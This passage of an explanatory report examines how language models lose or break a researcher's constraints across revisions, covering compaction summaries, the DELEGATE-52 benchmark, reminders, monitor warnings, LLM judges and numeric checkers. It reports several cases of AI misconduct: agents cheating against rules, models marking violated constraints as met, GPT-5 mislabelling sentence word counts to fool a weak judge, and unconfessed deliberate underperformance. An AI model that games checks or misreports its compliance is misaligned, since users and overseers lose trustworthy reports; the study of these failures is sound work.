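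The same summaries lost rules, even though the summarising prompt asked for constraints "that should persist". Agents rebuilding a program had to follow three rules against cheating: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. On average, the first summary left out 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. Each summary drew on the one before it, so a lost rule could not be recovered. Claude Opus 4.6 left out 0.51 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 left out 1.76 and GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.73.

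Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real coding sessions in which people worked with an agent. They used a language model to extract 269 constraints that still applied when compaction happened, then checked in another pass whether the next summary preserved them.

| Type of constraint | Dropped from the next summary |
|---|---|
| What to build | 6.2% |
| How to go about the work | 35.9% |
| What not to do or touch | 36.8% |
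| All constraints | 19% |

These figures explain how the scores can hold up. The score measures the finished product, and the agent can recover most of what it needs for that from files it has already written. It can tell from a half-built program what the program is supposed to do, but not that the user banned internet access. An agent that ignores the ban can still produce a program that passes the tests. In Salle and colleagues' runs, however, the cheating began before the first compaction, so they did not show that losing the rules makes agents cheat.

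The overall loss of 19% can't be compared directly with the average loss of 83% in Wang and colleagues' test, because the two studies counted different things. Wang and colleagues put each constraint in the first message, usually unrelated to the rest of the session, and counted it as preserved only if the summary stated it as an instruction. In the coding sessions, more than a third of the constraints described the product itself, and a constraint counted as preserved if the summary clearly implied it. Summaries of those sessions lost more than a third of the bans and working instructions, and that figure is probably the better guide to the loss of the rules a researcher most needs to protect.

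In a research proposal, the draft serves the same purpose as the agent's files. If the model can still read a draft that specifies 400 participants, it can recover the planned sample size after compaction. But the draft may not include the minimum of 350 participants or the $50,000 budget cap. Bans are even harder to recover, because a proposal that follows a ban on social-media data contains no such data and may give no sign of the ban. The model could then add social-media data when the researcher next asks for "one more component". In an ordinary chat, the draft is part of the conversation, so compaction may replace it with a summary too, unless the researcher has saved it in a file the model can open.

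### Decisions can disappear too

A summary can also distort what the model had already worked out. *Wait...what was I doing?* (Woolford and Suzuki, 2026) examines a programming session in which an agent had found a way to do exactly what the user wanted. After compaction, the agent changed course and told the user the approach was impossible.

Woolford and Suzuki repeatedly reran the session from just before compaction with the same model, Qwen3.8-27B. Without compaction, the agent kept to its chosen approach in all 15 runs. After an ordinary model-written summary, it did so in 13 of 35. Their own method, which keeps all the user's messages and the agent's visible prose word for word, raised this to 24 of 35.

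They repeated part of the experiment with a newer model, GPT-6.1 Terra. The model kept to the approach in none of 20 runs after an ordinary summary and in 14 of 20 with a version of their method. Every ordinary summary described the earlier work as a finished investigation that had found no solution.

They chose this session because compaction had already caused trouble in it, so the rates can't be used to estimate how often such failures happen. The case shows that a summary can omit a decision or change its status. In research planning, a summary might similarly present a rejected design as still open, or an unchecked assumption about the available data as established. A list of hard constraints wouldn't prevent that, so a researcher might also want to record important decisions and the reasons for them.

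### What happens when a model keeps rewriting a document

Laban, who also led the 2025 study of tasks revealed in pieces, worked with Schnabel and Neville to test rewriting in a benchmark called DELEGATE-52. It uses real documents from 52 fields, including accounting ledgers, recipes, subtitles and computer programs.

An edit is hard to grade automatically without a correct version to compare it with. The benchmark avoids needing one by asking for an edit and then its inverse. In one task, the model splits an organisation's ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merges them back into one file in date order. If it makes no mistakes, the result matches the original. Software compares the two versions by content, so "200 g of butter" and "0.2 kg of butter" count as equal, but "800 g of butter" does not.

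The researchers chained ten of these pairs, for a total of 20 edits. The model received the current document in a new session each time, with no earlier conversation, so a long or summarised conversation can't explain the damage.

After 20 edits, the similarity to the original was 80.9% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 73.1% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 71.5% for GPT-5.4. The average loss was 25% for these three and about 50% for all 19 models. Laban, Schnabel and Neville called a model ready for a field if it scored at least 98% after 20 edits. Python programming was the only field where most models passed, with 17 of the 19 doing so. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model, passed in 11 of the 52 fields.

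Most of the damage came from occasional large failures, although the averages suggest a steady decline. Drops of at least 10 percentage points over a single edit and its inverse accounted for about 80% of the total loss. By the end, 38% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs and 55% of GPT-5.4's had included at least one such drop. So a model that has revised a document cleanly several times may still badly damage it on the next revision.

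Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the strongest ones mostly altered it. Alteration is the bigger problem for a research proposal because a misstated requirement, such as the minimum population in the measles study, is harder to spot than a missing one.

Scores were lower on longer documents. After 20 edits, GPT-5.4 scored 91.4% on documents of about 1,000 tokens and 59.9% on documents of about 10,000. The four models tested with simple tools for reading and writing files and running code scored about six points lower on average than they did without them.

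### What DELEGATE-52 implies for a proposal

The 25% figure measures similarity to an original document, with weights that depend on the field, so it doesn't mean that a proposal loses a quarter of its requirements after 20 revisions. A proposal could still meet every hard constraint after extensive changes, and a one-digit change could be enough to break one.

The edits were also unlike most requests to improve a proposal. Many of them reorganised the whole document, and these were harder for models than local changes. Every edit had to be reversible, which rules out requests such as "make it more novel". A researcher who asks for that wants the content to change, so a difference from the previous draft isn't necessarily a fault.

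Another weakness of the method is that it checks only the result of each pair of edits, so a model could do the first edit badly and still restore the original. Researchers in machine translation have long known this problem from translating a text into another language and back. *INVAR-Agri* (2026), a study of multilingual machinery manuals, cites early work in which a bad translation of the idiom "tit for tat" came back perfect. Laban, Schnabel and Neville acknowledge the problem. A language model checked a sample of their edits and found that 16.7% carried out only part of the instruction, which probably made them easier to reverse and the scores too high. On the other hand, some of the measured damage may have come from undoing complicated edits, which a researcher rarely needs to do. It is therefore unclear whether ordinary revision does more or less harm than the benchmark suggests.

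After the paper drew wide attention, the researchers published a clarification, *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, on Microsoft's research blog in May 2026. They described DELEGATE-52 as a stress test with little human oversight, and said that their simple tools don't represent commercial systems, which can reduce the damage by checking their own work. That is plausible, but they give no measurements of how much such checks help.

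The spring 2026 scores are also a poor estimate of how the best models perform now, because models have improved quickly and current ones may do better. GPT-4o scored 14.7%, and GPT-5.4, released 16 months after the GPT-4o version tested, scored 71.5%.

Even one unnecessary revision may make a text worse. In *Diagnose, Then Repair* (2026), a study of English-to-German translation, Claude Sonnet 4.5 corrected a set of translations, and seven models then each tried to improve them again. The quality score fell for five of the seven, stayed the same for one and rose slightly for one. Most of the falls were under one point on a score of about 90, so this is weak evidence that another round of polishing can do harm.

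For proposals, the most useful lesson from DELEGATE-52 is that a revision can change text it was supposed to leave alone. This happened in the benchmark even though every edit took place in a new session, so starting a new session avoids the problems of a long conversation but doesn't protect the draft. A researcher can reduce the risk by asking for changes to one section at a time and pasting the result into a master copy, so that the model never rewrites the rest. If the model returns a whole new draft, ordinary document-comparison software will show every change, including those the researcher didn't request.

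## Does restating the requirements keep the proposal within them?

Restating the requirements helps some models but does little for others. In DriftBench, two reminders during the session clearly lowered the knows-but-violates rate for two of the seven models. Warnings from a second model clearly lowered the rate for one of the four models that received them. Experiments on simpler tasks often found larger benefits, as long as the repeated requirements were correct and up to date.

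### Three practices that look alike

A researcher can paste the brief into the conversation again, ask the model to restate it, or have a second model check each draft and report any broken constraints to the first.

Asking the model to restate the requirements puts them back into the most recent part of the conversation, which could help a model that overlooks them while writing. It can also reveal that a requirement is missing. But it can't bring back one the model no longer has, and it can introduce an error. In the measles session, two of the five restatements gave the wrong population floor, and in an ordinary chat that number would have become part of the conversation.

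Pasting the brief avoids both problems, because the wording comes from the researcher. The model still has to detect where its draft departs from that wording. A warning from the second model that names the broken constraint removes this step, but it's only useful if that model has assessed the draft correctly.

None of these practices guarantees that the next draft complies, because a model can have the requirements available without obeying them. *StateWise* (Varshney and Yadav, 2026) uses conversations in which a user adds, changes and withdraws formatting rules. After training, Llama-3.1-8B correctly listed both the current and the withdrawn rules on 92% of turns, yet it followed 25.8% of the withdrawn rules, up from 11.0% before training. Another round of training, mostly on pairs of answers in which the worse one followed a withdrawn rule, cut this to 4.2% without making the lists more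 accurate.

### Reminders in DriftBench

In DriftBench's checkpointed condition, the user makes the usual requests for improvement, but an extra turn after turns 2 and 4 refers the model back to the brief. Kruthof intended this to test whether forgetting explains the broken requirements, not as a remedy. If models broke requirements because they couldn't recall them, referring them back to the brief should have solved the problem.

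The table uses the original mixed judging, so Sonnet's row, which comes from the stricter GPT-5.4, can't be compared with the others.

| Model | Knows but violates, pressure | Knows but violates, with checkpoints | Mean adherence, pressure | Mean adherence, with checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.9% | 4.1% | 3.92 | 3.96 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 15.8% | 8.0% | 3.84 | 3.92 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.0% | 25.0% | 3.75 | 3.75 |
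| Qwen3-235B | 55.4% | 36.0% | 3.43 | 3.63 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 76.3% | 72.4% | 3.24 | 3.24 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.4% | 92.1% | 2.71 | 2.86 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.7% | 86.8% | 2.42 | 2.87 |

Only the drops for Qwen and Sonnet are larger than chance would easily explain. The rates for the two OpenAI models roughly halved, but the counts were small, with flawed proposals falling from 6 to 3 for GPT-5.4 and from 12 to 6 for GPT-5.4-mini. Across all seven models, the share of proposals scoring below 4 on adherence fell from 53.2% to 46.6%. The single-turn share was 33.2%, so the checkpoints reversed about a third of the increase over single-turn.

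Sonnet's rate reflects little of its benefit from the checkpoints because the strict judge rarely gave it a 4. Its mean adherence was 3.05 in single-turn sessions and fell by 0.63 points under pressure, and the checkpoints recovered 0.45 of those points. They also brought Sonnet's proposals back to the original research question, raising its score for this from 3.16 to 3.89, about the same as in single-turn sessions.

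The length limit on Sonnet's messages complicates the comparison. Among sessions whose final proposal stayed under the limit, the rate fell from 100% (26 of 26) to 55% (11 of 20). Kruthof bases his claim about Sonnet's recovery on these sessions, but they aren't a random sample. Sonnet may have written shorter proposals in the sessions where it kept to the brief. His later run with a higher limit did not include checkpointed sessions.

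Flash-Lite's small change may also be misleading. The table shows its results at a temperature of 1.0, while the models from other companies ran at 0.7. When Flash-Lite also ran at 0.7, the checkpoints lowered its rate from 82.9% to 59.2%, a larger drop than Qwen's. There is no obvious reason for reminders to work so much better at a slightly lower temperature, so chance may have affected one or both results. It is too early to conclude that reminders have little effect on Flash-Lite.

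Two features of DriftBench's design may have made reminders look less useful than they can be. The first checkpoint came after turn 2, when Flash-Lite's adherence had already fallen, so the model had to repair a flawed draft. DriftBench didn't test a reminder given with the first request for improvement. The standing prompt also required every answer to end with the objective and a constraint checklist, so all the models were already restating the brief on every turn. The experiment therefore measured the effect of two additional reminders, and the first reminder in an ordinary chat might help more.

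Judging by the human raters' labels, reminders may reduce the number of faults in a proposal more than they raise the chance that it has none. The raters found at least one violated constraint in 10 of 28 checkpointed proposals and in 15 of 41 written under plain pressure, almost the same share. But they judged only 14.0% of the constraints in the checkpointed proposals to be stretched or violated, compared with 24.8% under plain pressure. The pattern is tentative because there were so few proposals.

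Complexity inflation persisted when the requirements were restated. Its average score fell from 1.83 to 1.64, while single-turn proposals averaged about 0.35 under the same judging. This is understandable because the user still asks for another component after the first checkpoint, and restating the requirements doesn't cancel that request.

### Warnings from a second model

Kruthof also used DriftBench's automated monitor, GPT-5.4-mini, to warn the models. When the monitor found a clear violation, the software inserted a warning before the next turn, naming the violated constraint. He tried this with the four models that had the highest knows-but-violates rates, using one session per brief.

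| Model | Without warnings | With warnings | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.7% | 97.4% | −1.3 (−12.2 to 4.8) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.4% | 89.2% | −4.2 (−18.6 to 6.0) |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 76.3% | 50.0% | −26.3 (−43.5 to −7.8) |
| Qwen3-235B | 55.4% | 57.9% | +2.5 (−16.6 to 20.7) |

The warnings clearly helped Flash-Lite. For the other three models, the intervals are too wide to rule out a benefit, and Qwen's rate could have fallen by 17 points or risen by 21. Mean adherence rose by 0.47 points for Sonnet and 0.24 for Llama, so the warnings may have brought their proposals closer to the requirements without making many of them fully compliant. Complexity also fell from about 1.9 to 1.2 for both Flash-Lite and Llama. However, the monitored sessions ran on different dates from the sessions they are compared with.

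The monitor may have been part of the problem. The published counts imply that it flagged about 35% of the constraints it checked after turns 2 to 5. In the same models' unmonitored final proposals, Opus marked an average of 9% as unmet. The monitor read earlier drafts and may have been stricter, which could explain some of the gap, but some of its warnings were probably false alarms. Revising a proposal in response to a false alarm can't improve its compliance and might spoil a part that already complied.

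The monitor often flagged the same constraint repeatedly. If it had named a constraint in one warning, it named it again in the next 65.3% of the time, compared with 50.2% for constraints that weren't in the previous warning. This difference isn't enough to conclude that models ignore the warnings or that warnings make things worse.

But the monitor selected which constraints to warn about, so those that are hard to meet, or that it misread every time, would be flagged repeatedly whether or not warnings work. Judging the warnings requires knowing how often the monitor would have flagged the same constraints again if the model had received no warning. If that rate were 80%, then the 65.3% rate with warnings would mean that they had fixed a good share of the faults. Kruthof has no such comparison and describes the pattern as selection. An experiment could settle the matter by having the monitor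 flag constraints as before but withholding half of the warnings at random.

### Repeating instructions in other tasks

Whether restating the requirements helps can depend on who writes the list. Before training Llama-3.1-8B, Varshney and Yadav instructed it to write out its current rules before each answer. Its adherence to those rules fell from 79.3% to 58.7%, and the share of conversations without a single error fell from 27.5% to 8.8%. The model's lists omitted some rules, confused one rule with another and invented others. Only 0.3% of the lists matched the true list exactly.

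In a separate test, software gave the same model a correct list on every turn. Adherence rose from 79.9% to 87.7%, and error-free conversations rose from 29% to 39%. The contrast supports pasting in the original brief instead of relying on the model's version. But both results come from a small model following formatting rules. A current commercial model would probably write a much better list, and DriftBench's models nearly always restated the brief correctly.

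The same test gives a reason to leave superseded requirements out of a reminder. When the list also named withdrawn rules under the heading "do not follow", the model followed 38.0% of them, compared with 13.0% when it had no list. A reminder that states only the new version of a changed requirement is therefore safer. The result is weak evidence for leaving out the brief's banned moves as well, because the withdrawn rules had once been instructions to the model, whereas the banned moves were never allowed.

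*When LLMs Forget What They Believe* tested reminders on larger models. After each of 79 failed answers, the researchers told the model which constraint was in force and asked it to comply fully again. It did so in 49 cases (62%), though some models might have recovered on their next attempt anyway. The researchers also tried a combined method that puts the constraint at the start of every turn, rewords it as something a program or judge can verify, and lets the model retry up to twice if its answer fails the check. The table shows the share of answers on turn 12 that met both the user's request and the constraint.

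| Model | No reminder | Reminder | Combined method |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 96.0% | 97.6% | 99.2% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 96.0% | 97.6% | 98.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 88.0% | 92.0% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.0% | 65.6% | 78.4% |

The gains are largest where there was most room to improve. These percentages can't all come from the 25 answers per model in the main test at that depth, so the columns may be based on different samples and the gains are rough. The researchers attribute about 62% of the combined method's benefit to putting the constraint at the start of every turn, and 24% to checking and retrying, which fixed failures that remained despite the reminder. The constraints never changed in this test, so the results don't measure the harm that an outdated reminder can do.

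Dongre and colleagues reminded models of a goal instead of a rule. They had models play customers in retail and airline conversations and repeated the customer's goal on turns 4 and 7. A judge rated, from 1 to 5, how well the models stayed in role and pursued the goal. With the reminders, the ratings rose from 2.84 to 3.30 for Llama-3.1-8B, from 2.86 to 3.38 for Qwen2-7B and from 2.69 to 3.42 for Llama-3.1-70B. The models' word probabilities also moved 6% to 12% closer to those of GPT-4.1. In some cases, though, the models drifted away again after a reminder. Another table in the paper also gives ratings between 4.1 and 5.0 for what appears to be the same comparison, so the direction of the effect is more trustworthy than its size.

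Repetition can help even within a single message. A language model reads text in order, so it processes the beginning of a message before it has seen the end. If the message appears twice, the model has already seen all of it when it reads the second copy. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2025) tested this on seven models that had been told not to reason before answering. Repeating the whole message significantly improved accuracy in 47 of 70 tests and never significantly reduced it. Adding the same amount of meaningless text didn't help. In an extreme case, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite had to find the 25th name in a list of 50, and its accuracy rose from 21% to 97%.

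The benefit mostly disappeared when the models reasoned step by step, with 5 improvements, 1 decline and 22 ties. Leviathan and colleagues had expected this, because a model reasoning step by step often starts by repeating parts of the question. Pasting a brief twice into the same message is therefore unlikely to help a reasoning model much. The tests measured whether answers were correct, not whether they kept to constraints, and none involved a conversation.

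Putting the requirements last may also help. In the compaction study by Wang and colleagues, a constraint had far more effect just before the question than at the start of a long session. But the text before the question was also much shorter in that case, so we can't attribute the whole difference to position.

### When a reminder is worth the cost

Pasting in the brief is most worthwhile after compaction or at the start of a new session, because the requirements may no longer be in the context window. There is hardly any reason to skip it, since it takes a few seconds and adds little text, but the inbox experiment showed that it doesn't guarantee compliance.

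Restating the requirements is less certain to help in an ordinary session, where the brief is still in the context window. A reminder takes so little effort that it may still be worthwhile, particularly with a model that has already broken a requirement. It seems sensible to include the hard constraints in the same message as a request for a more novel or rigorous design, instead of waiting for the new draft. If the draft already has a fault, the researcher should point it out and ask the model to fix it, since a general reminder leaves the model to find the fault itself.

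Asking the model to restate the requirements is mainly useful for detecting when it has lost one. If the answer omits the budget cap or gives the wrong sample size, the researcher knows to paste in the original brief. A correct answer is much less informative, as the measles session showed.

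## Can a model be trusted to check the proposal?

A model can't be trusted to check the proposal on its own. In DriftBench, the models never marked a constraint as unmet in their own checklists, and a separate judge caught only five of the 30 proposals in which human readers found a violation. Harsher instructions make judges reject more flawed proposals, but also more good ones. Simple programs can check numerical limits, but more than half of DriftBench's constraints can't be checked this way. A judge's warning is worth following up, but a clean result is only weak evidence that the proposal complies.

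### A checklist that never flags anything

Kruthof compared the models' final checklists with the verdicts of a judge that assessed each hard constraint separately. Of the 282 constraints that the judge marked as stretched or violated, 229 appeared in the checklists. The models flagged none of these 229. They marked 196 as met and 27 as met with some hedging, and gave no verdict on the other six.

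The models didn't flag any of the 4,052 listed constraints that the judge considered satisfied either. A check is informative only if its result tends to differ between good and bad cases, and this one almost always gave the same result. The judge considered 229 of the 4,281 listed constraints unmet, so a constraint picked at random has a 5.3% chance of being unmet. Learning that the model didn't flag it leaves that chance at 5.3%. The hedges might help identify unmet constraints, but only if models hedge less often about constraints they have met.

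Some of the ticks were defensible, because the judge considered only 14 of the 282 constraints clearly violated, and a model might reasonably count a stretched constraint as met. When Claude Opus 4.6 reread 50 of the cases without seeing the judge's verdicts, it found that the proposal broke the constraint in six, complied in 19 and was unclear in 25. But seven of the 14 clearly violated constraints appeared in a checklist, and the models flagged none of those seven.

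The instructions may be partly responsible. The model had to write the checklist in the same reply as the final proposal, so flagging a violated constraint would have meant submitting a proposal while admitting that it failed. Asking for an honest report separately, after the proposal is finished, might work better.

### Training a model to admit its failures

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment with such a report. After answering, the model is prompted to write a "confession" that lists every instruction the answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. During training, a reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and that score has no effect on the reward for the answer, so admitting a fault does not reduce the model's reward.

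OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke bad behaviour. On average, the probability that the model broke an instruction and then didn't confess was 4.4%. That figure is out of all answers, so the share of failures that went unreported depends on how often the model failed. If it broke an instruction in half of its answers, it left about 9% of those failures unreported, but if it broke one in a tenth of its answers, it left 44% unreported.

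One task closely resembles a checklist with a tick beside a wrong number. The user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, whether or not the count was right, which could fool the weak judge that scored its answers. In its confession, the model reported that it had not met the word counts. The same judge scored the confessions, but they still became more accurate during training. By the end, the model confessed to nearly all of its failures on this kind of task.

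Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, suggest that this works because an honest admission is easier to produce and verify than a convincing lie. They also compared confessions before and after training, and found that training made a model that had behaved badly more likely to name the instruction it had broken instead of just saying it was unsure. Confessions got worse on one test, mostly because the model admitted to giving wrong answers but not to doing so to avoid scoring too well.

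The method has an important weakness for research proposals. Most of the failures it missed occurred when the instructions were ambiguous or the model didn't realise it had made a mistake. Many broken constraints in a proposal are probably of this kind. For example, costs in two different sections may together exceed the budget, and a model that hasn't detected the overspend can't confess to it.

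A researcher can't apply this training to a commercial model, but can copy the format by asking, in a separate message, for a verdict on each constraint, the passage that supports each verdict and any doubts. OpenAI's experiments don't show how well this would work on research proposals. Since the model often expressed uncertainty even before the training, an answer such as "unsure" could at least help the researcher see which constraints to check.

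### When a model corrects its own work

A model that checks its own work can also be too strict. In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning Tasks*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) had GPT-4 solve puzzles, check its answers and retry if it found a fault, for up to 15 rounds. For comparison, they replaced GPT-4 as the checker with a program that was always correct.

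The first three tasks were making 24 from four numbers, colouring the points of a network so that no linked points share a colour, and planning how to stack blocks. The fourth, Mystery Blocksworld, is the block puzzle with its terms disguised. The table gives the share of puzzles solved and then GPT-4's errors as a checker.

| Task | One attempt | GPT-4 as checker | Program as checker | Correct answers GPT-4 rejected | Wrong answers GPT-4 accepted |
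|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 20.7% | 10.4% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 95.8% | 6.5% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 15.5% | 18.6% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% | 97.1% | 0.5% |

Self-checking lowered the score on three of the four tasks. In graph colouring, GPT-4 caught most of the wrong answers but also rejected 113 of 118 correct ones, usually replacing them with something worse. The program raised the score on every task, but most of that gain didn't depend on feedback. Simply asking GPT-4 the same question up to 15 times and letting the program pick out a correct answer solved 40% of the graph-colouring puzzles.

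GPT-4 is long out of date, and self-checking can improve. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) found that training models specifically to check their own solutions made even small models much better at it. But any imperfect checker can still raise false alarms. If a model wrongly reports that a proposal breaks its brief, the next revision may damage a draft that was fine.

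### What a separate judge catches

A checker's *sensitivity* is the share of flawed proposals it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of compliant proposals it clears. It needs to score well on both, since it could get perfect sensitivity by flagging everything or perfect specificity by flagging nothing.

Kruthof estimated the judges' sensitivity and specificity for DriftBench by comparing the scores from the original mixed judging with human labels on 109 proposals. If a score of 2 or lower counts as a flag, the judges flagged five of the 30 proposals in which the human readers had found a violation, a sensitivity of 16.7%. They cleared 77 of the other 79, a specificity of 97.5%.

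A flag from these judges was therefore worth taking seriously, since five of the seven proposals they flagged contained a violation. A pass was only weak evidence that a proposal met its constraints, because 25 of the 102 proposals they cleared (24.5%) also contained a violation. The rate across all 109 proposals was 27.5%, so a pass lowered the risk by only three percentage points.

A researcher could instead investigate every proposal that scores below 4. This would catch at least as many violations but produce more false alarms, and the number of flags would depend heavily on how strict the judge is.

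The checklists that the models added at the end of their proposals may have influenced the judges, and the human readers never saw them. Kruthof acknowledges that this could explain part of the gap. Judging the same proposals again without the checklists would be an easy test, and a researcher using a judge can remove the checklist without waiting for the result.

Judges don't seem to need the earlier conversation to score a proposal. In an analysis that predates the paper's corrections, a judge that read only the brief and the final proposal gave scores similar to those of a judge that also read the conversation. Both found an average drop in adherence of 0.25 points under pressure.

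### Planted violations are easier to spot

The judges in *SEQUOR*, the benchmark of 50-turn conversations, seem far better at detecting violations. For each of 500 pairs of a constraint and a task, Canaverde and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 each to write one answer that followed the constraint and one that broke it. Four candidate judges identified 98.1% to 98.8% of the deliberate violations, but confirmed only 84.9% to 91.1% of the answers written to follow the constraint.

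These judges had high sensitivity and somewhat lower specificity, the opposite of DriftBench's. The difference probably comes more from the tests than from the judges. A model told to break a rule against pronouns can do so openly, and may use them in every sentence. A model writing a research proposal is usually trying to comply, or at least to appear to. The violation may be a single number in a long document, in a sentence that otherwise looks right, and the checklist may mark the constraint as met.

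*SEQUOR*'s constraints were also unusually easy to judge. Canaverde and colleagues had already removed any constraint on which three judges often disagreed, and those three judges were among the four tested later. The judges also had to check only one constraint per answer. However, the specificity figures may be slightly too low. The researchers inspected only some of the answers, so some answers written to comply may have broken the constraint, and the judges would have been right to reject them.

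Planting an obvious error in a proposal is therefore a poor way to test a judge. The researcher learns something useful if the judge misses it, but a judge that catches a $500,000 budget under a $50,000 cap may still miss an overrun that becomes apparent only when the reader adds up several items.

### The whole proposal or one constraint at a time?

Across DriftBench, checking the constraints separately led to more lenient judgments. In the measles session, however, Claude Opus 4.6 treated the wrong population floor as a clear violation only when it checked the constraints separately.

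When Opus judged whole proposals, it scored about half of the 530 written under pressure below 4 for adherence. When it checked each constraint separately, it marked 199 constraints as stretched and 12 as violated, so by this check at most 40% of the proposals had a stretched or violated constraint. One possible reason for the difference is that Opus also scored qualities such as complexity when judging whole proposals, and may have lowered the adherence score for unnecessary additions.

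Separate checks also missed most of what the human readers found. Judges and humans both assessed 486 constraints in 78 proposals by the five commercial models. The humans marked 61 as stretched or violated, and the judges marked 26. The published counts imply that only 13 constraints were marked by both, which gives the separate checks a sensitivity of 21% and a specificity of 97%. Of the 27 constraints that the humans considered clearly violated, the judges marked 21 as satisfied and six as stretched.

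These figures are close to the results for whole-proposal scoring, but they are calculated over constraints instead of proposals and exclude two models, so they can't show which procedure is better. No one seems to have compared the two procedures like for like against human labels.

Separate checks still have a practical advantage, because each verdict concerns one constraint and can cite the relevant passage. A researcher can read that passage and decide whether the verdict is right, which is much harder to do with an overall score of 3.

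### Telling the judge to be harsher

An obvious remedy for lenient judges is to tell them to be sceptical. When Kruthof gave GPT-5.4 a sceptical prompt, the model found a clear violation in 174 (87%) of 200 proposals that had counted toward the knows-but-violates rate. The original judges had given about three-quarters of such proposals a 3.

However, the sceptical judge also found clear violations in more than half of the single-turn proposals, while the human readers found them in 2 of 26. The judge and the readers assessed different sets of proposals, but the gap is so large that many of this judge's flags were probably false alarms by the readers' standard.

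A larger test found the same trade-off on a related question. In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models whether the experiments in a research proposal could properly test its hypothesis. They built 1,099 proposals from papers submitted to the ICLR conference, using a language model to extract each plan without its results. They labelled each proposal sound or flawed based on the conference reviewers' soundness ratings for the original paper, and left out papers with middling ratings.

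With an ordinary prompt, the models approved 74.0% of the flawed proposals on average. These approvals are called false positives because "sound" is treated as the positive result. With a harsher prompt, which instructed them to assume that a proposal was flawed unless it was clearly strong, the models approved 19.9% of the flawed proposals but only 36.2% of the sound ones.

The table gives sensitivity, the share of flawed proposals rejected, and specificity, the share of sound proposals approved.

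| Model | Sensitivity, ordinary prompt | Specificity, ordinary prompt | Sensitivity, harsher prompt | Specificity, harsher prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 12 models | 26.0% | 91.8% | 80.1% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 64.6% | 74.6% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 28.2% | 97.2% | 72.2% | 66.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37.2% | 94.8% | 94.4% | 18.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.0% | 96.1% | 89.1% | 35.9% |
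| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.0% | 99.4% | 39.3% | 76.1% |

A judge that guessed at random would have a sensitivity and specificity that sum to about 100%. The average sum was 117.8% with the ordinary prompt and 116.3% with the harsher one. On average, the harsher prompt made the models reject more proposals without making them any better at telling flawed proposals from sound ones. But Claude Opus 4.6 improved considerably with the harsher prompt, while GPT-5.4, the best of the 12 with the ordinary prompt, rejected every proposal, which made it useless as a filter.

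The conference reviewers behind the labels had seen the results and the models had not, so a paper might have received a low rating because its experiments turned out badly. Ho and colleagues therefore had 12 machine-learning researchers assess 327 of the proposals from the plan alone. With the ordinary prompt, the models still approved 64.8% of the proposals these researchers judged flawed.

*SoundnessBench* also shows that planted faults are much easier to detect than the flaws reviewers identify. When Ho and colleagues inserted severe mismatches between hypothesis and experiment into 100 sound proposals, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%. With the same kind of prompt, it approved 35.4% of the proposals that reviewers had considered flawed.

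Soundness is separate from compliance with a brief, since a well-designed study can still exceed its budget. Soundness also seems harder to judge than compliance, because no list states what the proposal must contain. The results can't be used to estimate how often a judge will miss a broken constraint, but they suggest that a researcher shouldn't expect a sterner prompt to fix an unreliable judge. Both experiments used models that newer ones have since replaced.

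### What a program can check

A program can compare numbers unaffected by a confident tone. Kruthof wrote checkers for the 104 of DriftBench's 234 hard constraints that contain a testable number. These constraints include 37 limits on counts, 23 limits on durations, 16 numerical ranges and five budget caps. For 14 of the 104, the checker can test only one part of the constraint. Another seven use the number to define a term, so the checker can confirm that the proposal repeats the definition but not that the proposal applies it.

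The main difficulty is finding the right number in ordinary prose. Suppose the brief caps the budget at $50,000 and the proposal contains the sentence "Total costs will stay under $50,000". A naive program would find an acceptable figure and pass the proposal, even if the proposal contained no cost estimates. Kruthof's checkers therefore look for the proposal's own figure, such as a total of $47,300, and don't count a restated cap as evidence. In 1,335 cases, the checkers found only a restatement, so they could not establish whether the plan complied.

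The checkers also don't use the size of a subgroup to decide whether the whole sample is large enough. If the brief requires 350 participants, a pilot with 30 isn't a violation.

Bans are harder to check this way. A search for "social media" finds both proposals that use social-media data and proposals that promise not to. Kruthof left such constraints out.

In the 2,981 cases where the checkers found a usable value, they agreed with the constraint-by-constraint judge 96.3% of the time. This supports both less strongly than it appears to, because nearly all of the agreement is on constraints that neither marked as unmet. The judge marked 3.9% of the cases as unmet and the checkers marked 0.5%. If both had marked cases at random at those rates, they would still have agreed about 95.6% of the time.

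*Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. It is

kappa = (A − E) / (1 − E)

where A is the observed agreement and E is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. Here, A is 0.963 and E is about 0.956, so the checkers achieved only a small part of the possible improvement over chance. Kruthof's exact figure is 0.16. The percentages imply that the judge flagged about 116 cases and the checkers about 15, with only about ten in common.

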